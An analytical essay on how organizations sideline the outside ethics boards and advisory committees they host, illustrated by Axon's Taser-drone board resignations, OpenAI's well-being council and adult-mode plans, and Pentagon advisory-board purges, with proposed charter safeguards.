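# How institutions neutralize the outside oversight bodies they host, and which safeguards hold

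## What an embedded oversight body is and what counts as neutralizing it

An embedded oversight body is a group of outsiders, or an office with protected independence, that works inside or alongside the organization it checks and depends on that organization, its host, for access, money or members. One example is the outside ethics board that the Taser maker Axon convened for its policing technology. Another is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which reviews safety at the US Department of Energy's weapons sites. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside groups that work as embedded assessors, meaning evaluators inside an AI company under an agreement on access and publication.

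An oversight body is embedded in its host so that it can examine the host's work up close. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested AI models through external interfaces, while many of the risks depend on how a developer uses and governs its models internally, which is hard to judge from a distance. Much the same is true of a weapons plant or a research hospital. But an embedded body that depends on its host for access can also lose that access. The host can narrow what the body may examine, pick agreeable members, withhold records, ask for advice too late or leave a report unanswered, all without abolishing the body. A body is neutralized when it remains in place but loses its ability to learn, reach conclusions, publish them or get a response, whether or not anyone intended this.

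### Regulators, directors, auditors and contractors

A regulator draws its powers from law and can usually compel and punish, wherever its staff sit. Charnock and colleagues point to onsite inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. An inspector with a desk inside a plant may see the same people every day, as an embedded assessor would, but the inspector's right to be there comes from a statute, and the plant's managers cannot withdraw it. The distinction between a regulator and an embedded body is less clear when the state inspects itself. A national audit office also draws its powers from statute, but the government it audits may control its budget and appoint its head, and to that extent the government is its host.

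A board of directors governs the company and can dismiss its executives, so it is part of the host. Charnock and colleagues also treat a developer's board this way, with serious concerns escalated to it when the assessors and the staff have failed to resolve them.

Internal auditors also work for the host, however independent their position. The IIA, the professional institute that sets their standards, says their purpose is to strengthen the organization's ability to "create, protect, and sustain value", and wants them directly accountable to the board. Their findings normally go no further than the board. US law draws a similar line between insiders and outsiders. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, now a chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 5* (2024), governs most committees that advise federal agencies but excludes those made up wholly of federal officers or employees.

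A one-off contractor is harder to distinguish from an embedded body. The contractor comes from outside, but the client usually frames the question and receives the report. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which draws on studies of early audit practice, many assessments labelled "external" were hybrids in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. An embedded body has a standing role, on terms that the host cannot rewrite for each job. An assessor on a short contract may come close to that if the contract fixes access and publication in advance, but without such terms the assessor is embedded only in the sense of working on the host's premises.

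### What the body needs from its host

An embedded oversight body needs five things. The first is a mandate, the written statement of what it may examine and what it may do about it. The second is members who can judge the subject and whom the host cannot easily remove. It also needs information, and time, which means both enough hours to do the work and involvement early enough to influence the decision. Last, it needs an audience that responds to it. All of these depend on having staff to read the records and money to pay them.

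People who design oversight bodies in quite different settings have arrived at similar lists. INTOSAI, the international organization of national audit offices, adopted the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* in 2007, and most of its eight principles closely match the five needs. The Federal Advisory Committee Act also has guidelines for anyone creating a new committee.

| Need | INTOSAI, for national audit offices | U.S. Code, for federal advisory committees |
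|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Sufficiently broad, with full discretion in choosing and running audits | A clearly defined purpose |
| Members | Long fixed terms; appointment and removal by a process independent of the executive | A fair balance of viewpoints; no inappropriate influence from whoever appoints them |
| Information | Timely, direct and free access to all necessary documents | Nothing in the guidelines |
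| Time | Freedom to decide when to report | Provisions, where needed, on reporting dates and the committee's duration |
| An audience that answers | Follow-up on recommendations, through the legislature or the audited body's board | A report to Congress within a year, for committees that advise the President |
| Staff and money | Adequate resources, outside the executive's control | Adequate staff, quarters and funds |

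The right-hand column has two gaps. The guidelines give a committee no right to the agency's records, so even a balanced and well-funded committee may know only what officials choose to tell it. They also only partly include a duty to respond, which is a rule that the host must publicly accept or reject a finding, with reasons and by a deadline. The President or a delegate must send Congress either proposals for action or reasons for inaction, but this provision does not cover the many committees that advise an agency head.

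The needs also depend on one another. A broad mandate does little for an audit office that cannot pay for audits, as the IMF (2023) noted in a commentary on the Mexico Declaration, and publication achieves less where nobody follows up the recommendations. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, similarly warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" without access, resources and weight in actual decisions. A designer therefore cannot make up for one unmet need by meeting another generously. For example, unlimited access to records is of little use to four part-time members with no staff.

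A good charter does not prove that an oversight body is independent in practice, either. The first INTOSAI principle calls for both a legal framework and its application in fact, which separates formal independence under the rules from actual independence. The declaration acknowledges that no audit office meets all of its detailed provisions. Oversight bodies normally fall short of an ideal list, so a shortfall alone does not show that a host has neutralized one.

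### The ladder of powers: advise, publish, delay, block

Bodies with the same needs may hold very different powers. The weakest is the power to advise. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a committee's function is "advisory only", and the responsible official decides every matter the committee considers. An official who disregards the advice breaks no rule, and if the advice is private, few people will know it was disregarded.

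An oversight body with the power to publish can reach readers whom the host does not control. Under INTOSAI's principles, audit offices are free to decide what their reports contain and to publish them once the proper authority has received them. The government can still do exactly as it planned, but other people will have read the objection, and the consequences for the government depend largely on who those readers are.

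Dutch works councils show how delay can work as a safeguard. Their members are employees, so they are not embedded oversight bodies in the sense used here, but they are a useful comparison because few laws set out the procedure so fully. Under SER's *Works Councils Act*, an English text of the law from the Dutch Social and Economic Council, an employer planning certain major decisions must ask for the council's advice while it can still significantly affect the outcome. If the employer departs from the advice, it must give the council its reasons and then wait a month before acting. During that month the council may appeal to a specialist chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which can order the employer to rescind the decision. The council must meet a demanding standard, showing that the employer could not in all fairness have reached the decision after weighing the interests involved.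 The wait would achieve little without the right to appeal, but with it, the decision stays reversible while a judge reviews it.

The same Act also lets the council block some decisions. Rules on working hours or on systems for monitoring staff need its endorsement, and a decision taken without it is invalid if the council objects in writing within a month. A judge can authorize the decision if the council's refusal was unreasonable or the enterprise has important enough reasons. US institutional review boards, which review research on human subjects, have a simpler veto. Under the food and drug rules in the eCFR's *Review by institution*, officials of a hospital or university may reject research that the board has approved, but they may not approve research that it has not. HHS, the US health department, also requires boards to have authority to suspend or terminate approval of a study that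 breaks the board's requirements or has led to unexpected serious harm.

A high place on the ladder does not make up for lacking something the body needs. In one published determination, HHS found that the members present at a review board's meetings lacked the background and expertise to review the research in front of them. The board had the power to stop any study but could not tell which ones to stop. A body that has one power also does not always have the others. For example, a review board can halt a trial without having any public platform, while an audit office may be free to publish but unable to halt anything. Because a body cannot veto a plan it never receives, a strong power also gives the host a stronger motive to avoid the referral, the step that puts a decision before the body.

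### A test for neutralization

One question serves as the test: could this body have reached, published and had answered a finding the host disliked?

The test is whether an unwelcome finding could have got through, because a body's record of findings is a poor guide. A council that has approved forty projects in a row may have examined them all carefully and found them sound. We can apply the test by tracing a single unwelcome finding that was plausible at the time. Suppose a company is about to sell a face-recognition product that makes far more errors on dark-skinned faces. Did the product fall within the council's mandate? Would any member have recognized the problem? Who held the error rates, and did they have to hand them over before the launch? Could the members have released their conclusion without the company's consent, and did anyone then owe them a reply? If the finding would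 have been stopped at any of these points because of the host's terms or conduct, the host had neutralized the council for that decision.

The test requires the host to reply to the substance of what the body says, whether it agrees or refuses. It doesn't require the host to comply, because ministers and executives are responsible for their decisions, and a body that always got its way would be governing the host. Charnock and colleagues recommend something close to this for AI developers, who would publish a follow-up report on which recommendations they intend to adopt and how.

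Publication also needs a qualification, because hosts have real secrets. The same paper would give the developer a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the redactions were material to the conclusions. A body working on those terms passes the test, but it fails if the host can remove a passage for being embarrassing.

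Three invented cases show where the line falls.

An oversight body can lose an argument without being neutralized. Suppose a rail ministry wants to inspect its bridges every eighteen months instead of every twelve. It sends the plan and the inspection data to its panel of outside engineers ten weeks before the decision. The panel advises against the change and publishes its advice. The minister goes ahead, and explains the choice in a public letter that compares the panel's failure estimates with the ministry's own. The panel may well have been right about the bridges, but the ministry did not neutralize it. If the minister had sent the same letter after every report for five years, changing only the date, there would be reason to doubt that anyone was still responding to the panel's advice.

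A payments company has an ethics council whose charter covers "new uses of customer data". A product team starts selling location histories to advertisers and files the product internally as an extension of an existing service. Nobody refers it to the council, which meets four times that year and issues a favorable annual report. The council was neutralized for that decision because it had no chance to reach a finding, even if the team filed the product in good faith. One misfiled product doesn't prove that the company has a policy of bypassing the council, so the next step is to check what else was filed as an extension.

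A hospital gives its outside review board every record it requests, two analysts and the right to publish, and promises to reply within thirty days. The board's members skip meetings, don't read the mortality tables, and miss a rising death rate in one surgical unit. The board has failed, perhaps disgracefully, but the hospital has not neutralized it, because the board could have done its job and the hospital did nothing to prevent that. It would count as neutralization if the hospital had chosen those members because it knew they would not read the tables.

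### Capture and decoupling

The boundary in the hospital case is connected to the idea of capture, the better known of two related ideas from social science. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. They set a demanding standard of proof, which requires an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate action by the industry effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

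Capture distorts an overseer's decisions, whereas a neutralized body may still disagree sharply with its host but have no means of acting on the disagreement. Capture also requires intent, while neutralization depends on what the body was able to do. A charter, an access rule or a calendar can often show this without any evidence of motive, so neutralization is easier to establish than capture and is a milder accusation.

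In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that oversaw the railroads. Olney wrote that the courts had limited the commission's functions, so it satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", which is neutralization through the mandate. He added that such a commission would lean further toward the railroads' view as it aged, which is capture. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured. Carpenter and Moss object that it records only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected to happen. The same caution applies to any insider's boast of having neutralized an oversight body.

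Carpenter and Moss also argue that capture comes in degrees. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Neutralization also comes in degrees, and a body shut out of one kind of decision may still do useful work on the rest. The comparison is imperfect, because a body that cannot see a problem may still reassure people that there is none.

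The other idea is decoupling, in which organizations let a gap open between their formal structure and what people do every day. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, observe that organizations adopt many offices and procedures because the world around them expects it. Having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work, but applying them strictly would often get in the way of it. Because inspection could expose the gap, Meyer and Rowan argue, such organizations keep inspection to a minimum and turn what remains into ceremony. Hospitals, in their example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders help maintain the gap, as when accrediting agencies and boards of trustees accept credentials and vague goals at face value.

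An oversight body can become ceremonial even when everyone at the host is sincere. Meyer and Rowan describe the confidence that ceremony creates as "in no way fraudulent", and suggest that it may even be the best way to get people to do their best under awkward rules. Their article is a theoretical argument with illustrations, so it does not show how many oversight bodies are ceremonial. But it explains how this can happen without bad intent, and is the main reason for leaving intent out of the definition of neutralization.

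Decoupling is a common way to neutralize an oversight body, but either can occur without the other. A company may set up a council purely for appearances, give it a right to publish because respectable councils have one, and then find that the members use it. A host may also react against tight coupling, cutting off a body's access to records because its findings had begun to change daily work.

The test for neutralization does not measure whether an oversight body prevents harm. In a later development of the theory, Bromley and Powell (2012) argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that the gap between policy and practice has drawn attention away from a more prevalent gap between means and ends, in which an organization carries out its policies but it is unclear how they serve its goal. An oversight body may likewise examine everything, publish everything and get a careful reply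 each time while the harm it exists to prevent continues. Such a body would not count as neutralized, whether or not it is worth having.

### What the known cases leave out

Cases of embedded oversight become public mostly when they end in an open quarrel, with a resignation letter, a lawsuit or a leaked memo. When a host quietly drops a bad plan after a private warning, it leaves little trace, and neither side has much reason to publicize it. There is even less trace if the host never refers the plan to the oversight body, since the members may not know what they missed. The public record therefore undercounts both quiet successes and quiet failures, and nobody knows by how much. Carpenter and Moss complain of a related problem in the study of regulation, that scholars know far more about how capture makes regulation fail than about the conditions under which it succeeds.

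Public quarrels also leave out the most thoroughly neutralized bodies. To quarrel with its host in public, a body must have learned something and kept some means of saying it, and these bodies have done neither. The famous cases therefore probably involve bodies that were only partly neutralized. A body may be silent because it works well or because it has stopped working. Carpenter and Moss make a similar point about rules that nobody opposes, which may last because of capture, inertia or broad public support.

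The known cases can show that a method of neutralization exists and how it operates, and sometimes that a particular safeguard held when a host pushed against it. They cannot be used to estimate what share of ethics boards are ornamental, or to compare how often different legal forms fail, because nobody knows how many bodies never made the news.

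## Setting the mandate: which decisions reach the body

A host can avoid an unwelcome finding by never referring the decision to its oversight body, and the mandate determines how easily it can do so. Whoever drafts the mandate has to decide who defines the subject matter, who refers decisions, whether the host must refer a decision before publicly committing to it, and whether the body may open its own inquiries. Axon, according to its ethics board's chair, had promised to consult the board but announced a major plan without doing so. OpenAI told the public about a contentious product on the day it introduced its well-being advisers, whom it had not promised to consult.

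### What the drafter has to decide

A mandate can define its subject as a theme, a list of decisions or a kind of harm. A theme such as "well-being" is broad, but people can always dispute whether a particular product launch falls under it. A list is easier to check. The Dutch works council law uses one, so an employer that doesn't bring a listed decision to the council has plainly broken the rule. But new products seldom match the entries on an old list. A definition by harm, such as "any product that uses force on a person", covers new products better, but somebody has to judge whether each one fits. A host that judges alone can narrow the scope without amending the charter, for example by redefining a term. Leaving the judgment entirely to the body exposes the host to unlimited demands on its time, since people who care about ethics can find an ethical issue in almost anything.

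Hosts often control which decisions are referred to the oversight body. A product's manager may then decide whether the product is doubtful enough to need review, and few people have more to lose from a delay. A rule can remove that discretion by requiring review before the next step. The veto held by US hospital review boards has this effect, so a researcher who bypasses the board commits a violation that an inspector can find. An advisory body can't block a decision, but its mandate can still require the host to obtain its advice before acting.

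Advisers consulted after a plan has been announced tend to discuss how to carry it out, because whether to do it looks settled. Before the announcement, the host can abandon the plan and lose little beyond the work already done. Afterwards, the chief executive has to back down in public, and customers, staff and investors may have changed their own plans. The Dutch requirement to ask for advice while it can still matter is sound, but people can dispute whether a given request came early enough. A rule that requires referral before any public commitment is easier to enforce because press releases are dated.

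The power to open its own inquiries, which INTOSAI wants audit offices to have, protects an oversight body from having its agenda set by the host. Without that power, a council may say nothing about a product only because nobody asked it to. The power is of little use to members who don't know what the host is planning, but the plans are sometimes already public. Axon's chief executive and OpenAI had each published some version of their ideas more than a year before the announcements that caused the trouble.

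### Axon's Taser drones

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018. The board could only advise, and management was free to ignore it, as Barrett (2022) notes in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings*. It still had some influence. According to the press release *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), Axon followed the board's advice in 2019 and kept face recognition off its body cameras. It also accepted the board's objection to a tool for collecting data from social media. The press release came from the Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school that the board's chair, Barry Friedman, had founded.

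Axon first described an armed drone to its AI ethics board more than a year before nine of the board's members resigned. Police would use the drone to disarm someone from a distance when an officer might otherwise shoot. Members feared that officers would misuse it, that police would use more force, and that heavily policed communities would suffer most. In spring 2022 they voted 8 to 4 to recommend against even a limited pilot. Knowing that Axon might run the pilot anyway, they also insisted on the controls that a responsible trial would need. The board was starting work on a public report, the nine recalled in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

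Up to this point the arrangement was working. Axon had raised the idea early, and the members had spent more than a year considering it. They had concluded against the company's proposal and expected to publish their conclusion.

Less than ten days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced on June 2 that the company was starting to develop Taser drones for schools and other public places. In Smith's concept video, as Barrett describes it, the drones sit in ceiling housings that look like smoke detectors. When a teacher presses a panic button, a trained pilot flies them remotely. The plan also relied on cameras streaming in real time, a kind of surveillance the board had warned Axon against for years.

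The board had studied nearly the same device, but few of the questions the new plan raised. It had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, and the original concept involved no pervasive surveillance. A company in this position could truthfully tell the public that its ethics board had reviewed its Taser drone. Referring a product to the board is therefore a safeguard only if the referral also covers how the product will be used, because the same drone could replace a police pistol under one plan and be permanently installed in classrooms under another.

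The members wrote that none of them had expected such an announcement, but also that they had pleaded with Axon beforehand to pull back, so at least some must have had short notice. Friedman told The Markup about begging Smith not to go public without consulting the board, "as our operating principles required". Neither the members' statement nor The Markup quotes the clause that required this. The principles had once been on Axon's website, but by 2023 the address led only to a letter from Smith. If Friedman's description is right, the board had the kind of referral rule that designers usually recommend, and Axon broke it.

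Nine members resigned on June 6. Barrett and The Markup put the board's size at 12, while the resigning members' press release put it at 13. The higher figure is better because it comes from people who sat on the board. The lower one may come from the 8 to 4 vote, which accounts for only 12 members. The members did not explain the missing vote.

Smith had announced a pause the day before, on Sunday, June 5, and promised to consult more widely. Axon said that its June 2 announcement was an attempt to start a conversation, and that it was unfortunate members had withdrawn before the company could address their technical questions. Smith's June 2 post did invite a public discussion of the ethics, but it opened with the news that Axon was "officially beginning development", which fits poorly with the company's account.

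Axon also defended the drones on their merits. In its reply to a shareholder proposal, it estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal police shootings in a Washington Post dataset, and that drones combined with a better handheld Taser might avert up to 72%. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked for it. Even if these figures are right, they support only the police tool that the board had already examined, not drones in school ceilings.

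Axon bypassed the board on the schools plan. It neither followed nor overruled the board on the narrow pilot, because the larger announcement made that question moot. The pause gave the members some of what they had asked for, but it came after a public outcry, so it is weak evidence that their vote persuaded the company. The shareholder behind the proposal, the Jubitz Family Foundation, complained that Axon had also failed to seek meaningful input from its coalition of community leaders and its own vice president for community impact.

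The company remained interested after the pause. In January 2023 the former members published a report recommending, among other things, that a human make any decision to use force and that local lawmakers be required to approve the drones. That April Axon wrote about exploring robots with "less-lethal" payloads in the longer term, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and unmanned ground vehicles. The purchase does not show that Axon had revived the schools plan. The company told The Markup in September 2023 that the idea was at an early stage and that it had no such product for sale.

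By then Axon had a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which it unveiled in September 2022. The company calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. Its remit is to advise on "a limited number of products per year". If Axon also picks the products, that limit lets it leave out a contentious one without breaking any rule. When The Markup asked whether the council was advising on armed drones, Axon did not answer directly.

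### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI set looser terms for its advisers. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a council of outside experts who would advise on its "product, research, and policy decisions" while OpenAI remained accountable for those decisions. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) formally introduced the council on October 14. Members would advise, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI, and OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings. It did not commit to bringing any particular decision to the council, or to doing so before an announcement. The closest the terms come to an own-initiative power is the right to pose questions, which OpenAI did not promise to answer.

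Digital Watch lists the council's eight original members in *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. One of them, Sara Johansen, had become OpenAI's head of mental health and well-being product policy by August 2026, when the company published *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI*.

Much of the work that OpenAI has publicly credited to these advisers concerns protective features. It consulted individual members about parental controls before the council's formal launch, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes work with the council on a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact. The council's first meeting dealt mainly with the good that AI might do for mental well-being, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT*. A company has every reason to ask for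 advice on how to build a safeguard, but advice on whether to launch something is less welcome, and vague terms let the company decide when to seek it.

Hours after the company introduced the council, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults, a feature OpenAI planned to release in December. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The council had first met the week before, and OpenAI did not mention erotica in its description of that meeting.

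The subject was foreseeable. Seventeen months earlier, Michigan Public (2024) carried an NPR report about a document in which OpenAI wrote that it was exploring whether to allow such content "in age-appropriate contexts". Anyone drafting the council's terms in 2025 could have listed it as a matter to refer to the council.

Altman defended the plan as a question of adult freedom. He wrote that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the age limits with those for R-rated films (Fortune, 2025). The company also said it would treat users as under 18 whenever it could not confidently confirm their age. These are serious arguments, but a council on well-being might have accepted the principle of adult freedom and still questioned whether the age checks were reliable enough for the plan.

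That is roughly what happened, three months late. OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, and the members objected unanimously. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways in. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The age checks had at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, a rate that would let through about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Engadget and The Decoder both rely on the Journal's report for the council's objection, so neither independently confirms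 it. According to The Decoder's summary, OpenAI had told the members that it meant to proceed despite their concerns.

OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode in stages, and its reasons changed. The December date had already slipped to the first quarter of 2026. In early March the company delayed the launch again because it had higher-priority work, a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. Later that month the Journal still put the launch about a month away, according to Futurism. In the last week of March, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. It said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" and that it wanted long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any decision, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

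Emotional attachment had been one of the council's main worries, so its advice may have had some effect. But the company was also under pressure from others. Some employees doubted that the product fitted the company's mission, and one senior employee left over it. Engineers who trained models on sexual material found that the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Investors thought the product risked the company's reputation for little return. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), this may have been the decisive objection. When AFP asked for comment, the company had "nothing further to add", according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

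As of early September 2026, OpenAI had neither set a launch date for adult mode nor cancelled it, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit material. Adult mode does not appear to have launched since. OpenAI has meanwhile expanded its use of age detection, which the plan depends on. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI began moving every user it detects as under 18 into a stricter version of ChatGPT.

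On the published evidence, OpenAI bypassed the council in October and overruled it in January. Outsiders can't tell whether the company partly heeded the council in March, because OpenAI published neither the advice nor a reply to it. OpenAI kept to its terms throughout, providing the check-ins and conversation it had promised. The fault lay in the mandate, which let the company announce a product first and consult the council afterwards without breaking any commitment.

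### Clauses that would have changed the outcome

Better clauses would have changed what the two companies announced and when their advisers could object. They might not have affected what people could buy, because neither product had reached customers as of the last report.

The most useful clause would bar public commitment before review. The host could agree not to announce a product within the mandate, sign a contract for it or set its launch date until the body has had the full proposal for thirty days. Axon's board would then have seen the schools plan before the public did, and OpenAI's council could have raised the problem of age checks before Altman had promised anything. Thirty days is a significant delay for software that a team can build in a week, and a rival may launch first. But the delay would have been trivial in these two cases, because Axon had no drone to sell fifteen months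 after its announcement, and adult mode was still missing nine months after its target date. A chief executive who believes that lives depend on speed could have a shorter track, perhaps three days, but it should require an urgent need to deliver the product, whereas the only urgent step for Axon in June 2022 was the announcement.

Confidentiality is the harder part of that bargain. Outside members would know about products before they were announced, and in a listed company such as Axon the news could move the share price. Members would have to accept secrecy and limits on trading. Some good candidates would refuse, particularly campaigners and academics who are valuable to the board partly because they speak freely.

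A second safeguard is to require a new referral when a plan changes materially, with the changes named in advance: a new group of users, a new setting, a new source of data, or a new use of force. Axon's move from police operations to schools would clearly have required one. Product plans change all the time, so a long list of triggers would send teams back to the board every month. A short list keeps the interruptions tolerable. A new referral discloses little additional confidential information, since the members already know about the product.

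For OpenAI, the mandate could have named the decisions that mattered, such as allowing sexual or romantic content or relaxing a protection for minors. Such a list takes up almost no time until one of the named decisions comes up. The list can reveal what a company is thinking of doing, so a host may reasonably want to keep part of it private. OpenAI had little reason to do so for erotica, because it had published its interest in 2024.

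Members who can open inquiries on their own initiative could review decisions that a list misses. Each quarter, the host could give them a register of projects that touch their subject but that it has decided not to refer, with a one-line explanation for each, and the members could call in two or three a year. A team that files a new product as an extension of an old one would then at least have to write that down where an outsider can read it. Of all the clauses, this one poses the greatest risk to confidentiality, because such a register is close to a product roadmap. The host could reduce that risk by letting only the chair read it, on the premises. Briefing the members would slow down the staff involved, but the cap on inquiries would limit the delay.

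Axon's board might not have needed a register, because Smith's 2019 book, *The End of Killing*, includes an invented scene in which a Taser drone stops a shooting at a daycare center. With a clear right to open inquiries, members could have examined drones in schools at any time in the next three years, without the pressure of a recent massacre.

None of this helps if the host ignores the clause, as Friedman says Axon did. A mandate can attach a modest consequence by letting the body state publicly, at once and without the host's consent, that it did not review an announced product. The notice would embarrass the host but delay nothing, and it need not disclose more about the product than the host has just announced. As far as their statement shows, the members of Axon's board had no power to issue such a notice. Nine of them made the point by resigning, which also ended their work on the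 drone report as board members.

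## Choosing, keeping and removing members

Even when a referral rule brings decisions to an oversight body, the host may still decide who sits on it. The host can select people who are unlikely to object, or unlikely to notice a problem. It can leave seats empty until the body loses its quorum, the number of members it needs to act. It can also decline to renew a member's term, and may be able to dismiss a member before the term ends.

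Outsiders can see some of these methods more easily than others. A dismissal makes news, and the member can challenge it in court. Non-renewal leaves almost no evidence, because the host doesn't have to explain why a term ended on schedule. A member who hopes for a second term may also soften a report without being asked. Empty seats are visible on the membership list, but the host can always say it is still looking for candidates. Selection is the hardest to challenge, because nobody can show what a different member would have found.

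### The Pentagon's advisory boards

In early 2021 the US Defense Department had 42 advisory boards, on subjects ranging from defense policy to Arlington National Cemetery. The secretary of defense appoints most of their members. Between 2020 and 2025, three heads of the department in three successive administrations used that power to clear out boards.

The first was Christopher Miller, whom President Trump made acting secretary after the November 2020 election. That month the department removed 11 members of the Defense Policy Board, including former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Madeleine Albright. An official called this part of "long-considered changes", according to Fox News' *Firings, resignations rock Pentagon in final weeks of Trump term*. In December Miller replaced nine members of the Defense Business Board with 11 new ones, including Trump's former campaign manager and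 deputy campaign manager.

Miller said that the nine had been serving in "expired positions", but Michael Bayer, the board's ousted chairman, told Inside Defense that his term ran until late 2021. The Pentagon later amended its statement to say that it had "terminated" some members, ClickOnDetroit reported. At least some of the removals that Miller had first presented as non-renewals were therefore dismissals. Miller defended his ten choices for the policy board, including the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, by saying that they brought "extensive defense and national security affairs experience" (Federal Times, 2020). He was still making appointments on January 19, 2021, his last full day.

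President Biden's defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, went much further. His memo of January 30, the Department of Defense's *DoD Advisory Committees* (2021), suspended the work of every board, ordered a review, and ended the service of nearly all members whom he or his subordinates could appoint. More than 600 people served on the boards, and 31 of the 42 boards were to lose their members, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon chief purges defense boards; Trump loyalists out* (2021). Officials said hundreds of people had to go but could not give an exact number. Just over 30 of them were Miller's late appointees.

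In the memo, Austin cited only value and strategic priorities. His spokesman, John Kirby, said more frankly that the "frenetic activity" of the previous months had helped drive the decision. A senior official added that dismissing everyone was the fairest and most uniform way to proceed, according to The Hill's *Defense secretary removes hundreds of advisory board members in sweeping review*. Along with the policy and business boards, Austin emptied the committee that examines how the military investigates and prosecutes sexual assault.

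Austin could not remove members of the boards of visitors at the military academies, because the president appoints them. Trump appointees Sean Spicer and Kellyanne Conway therefore kept their seats. Placing the appointment power outside the host protected them from the secretary, but not from the new president, who now held that power.

The third clearance began on March 7, 2025, when the chief of staff to the new secretary, Pete Hegseth, paused most of the boards for a 45-day review. His memo reused much of Austin's wording, but it asked the boards to align with the department's priorities "and the President's goals", where Austin had written "and the National Defense Strategy". Each board's sponsor had to explain on one page how its advice had helped the country and how it fitted those goals.

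On April 23 Hegseth dismissed all members of the boards under review, except any his deputy kept for national security reasons. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Concluding Service of DoD Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that the department needed "fresh thinking to drive bold changes". The Latin Times' *Hegseth Fires Pentagon Advisory Board Members* reports "dozens" of dismissals, which looks low compared with the 2021 membership. The Intercept (2025) noted that the dismissals came after an aide Hegseth had fired criticized the policy board in an interview with Tucker Carlson. The review was already under way by then, so the interview can't have prompted it, but it may have influenced the outcome.

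Hegseth gave sponsors 30 days to recommend new members. About 14 months later, on June 29, 2026, he named 15 people to the Defense Policy Board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). NOTUS's *Hegseth Stocks Defense Policy Board With Trump Allies Following Purge* (2026) reports that one of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, runs a firm that invests in companies with Pentagon contracts. In September Hegseth went beyond choosing advisers, with plans to chair a new board on homeland defense himself, as Seck reported in *Hegseth to chair Pentagon’s new Homeland Defense advisory board* (2026).

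The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also merged its science and innovation boards into one. It said the merger would replace "competing recommendations" with coherent guidance, but getting competing recommendations is one reason to have more than one board. Under the *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter*, members serve for one to four years "with annual renewals", so a member with a four-year appointment can lose the seat after one year without anyone dismissing them. The board also works only on written tasks from the department's leaders, so it cannot open its own inquiries.

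### Whether leaders should choose their own advisers

All three secretaries could argue that voters elect a president to change direction, and that the secretary answers to the president and to Congress for the results. Advice is useful only to someone willing to hear it, and a secretary who inherits a hostile board will stop convening it and consult friends instead. Fixed terms also favor whoever made the last appointments. If Miller's appointees had been irremovable, people he picked as he was leaving office would have advised the administration that voters had just elected.

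In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Daily Signal commentary on a Supreme Court ruling discussed below, Smith (2026) makes a constitutional version of the argument. Smith argues that the Constitution gives executive authority to the president, so a president of either party must be able to remove people who exercise it.

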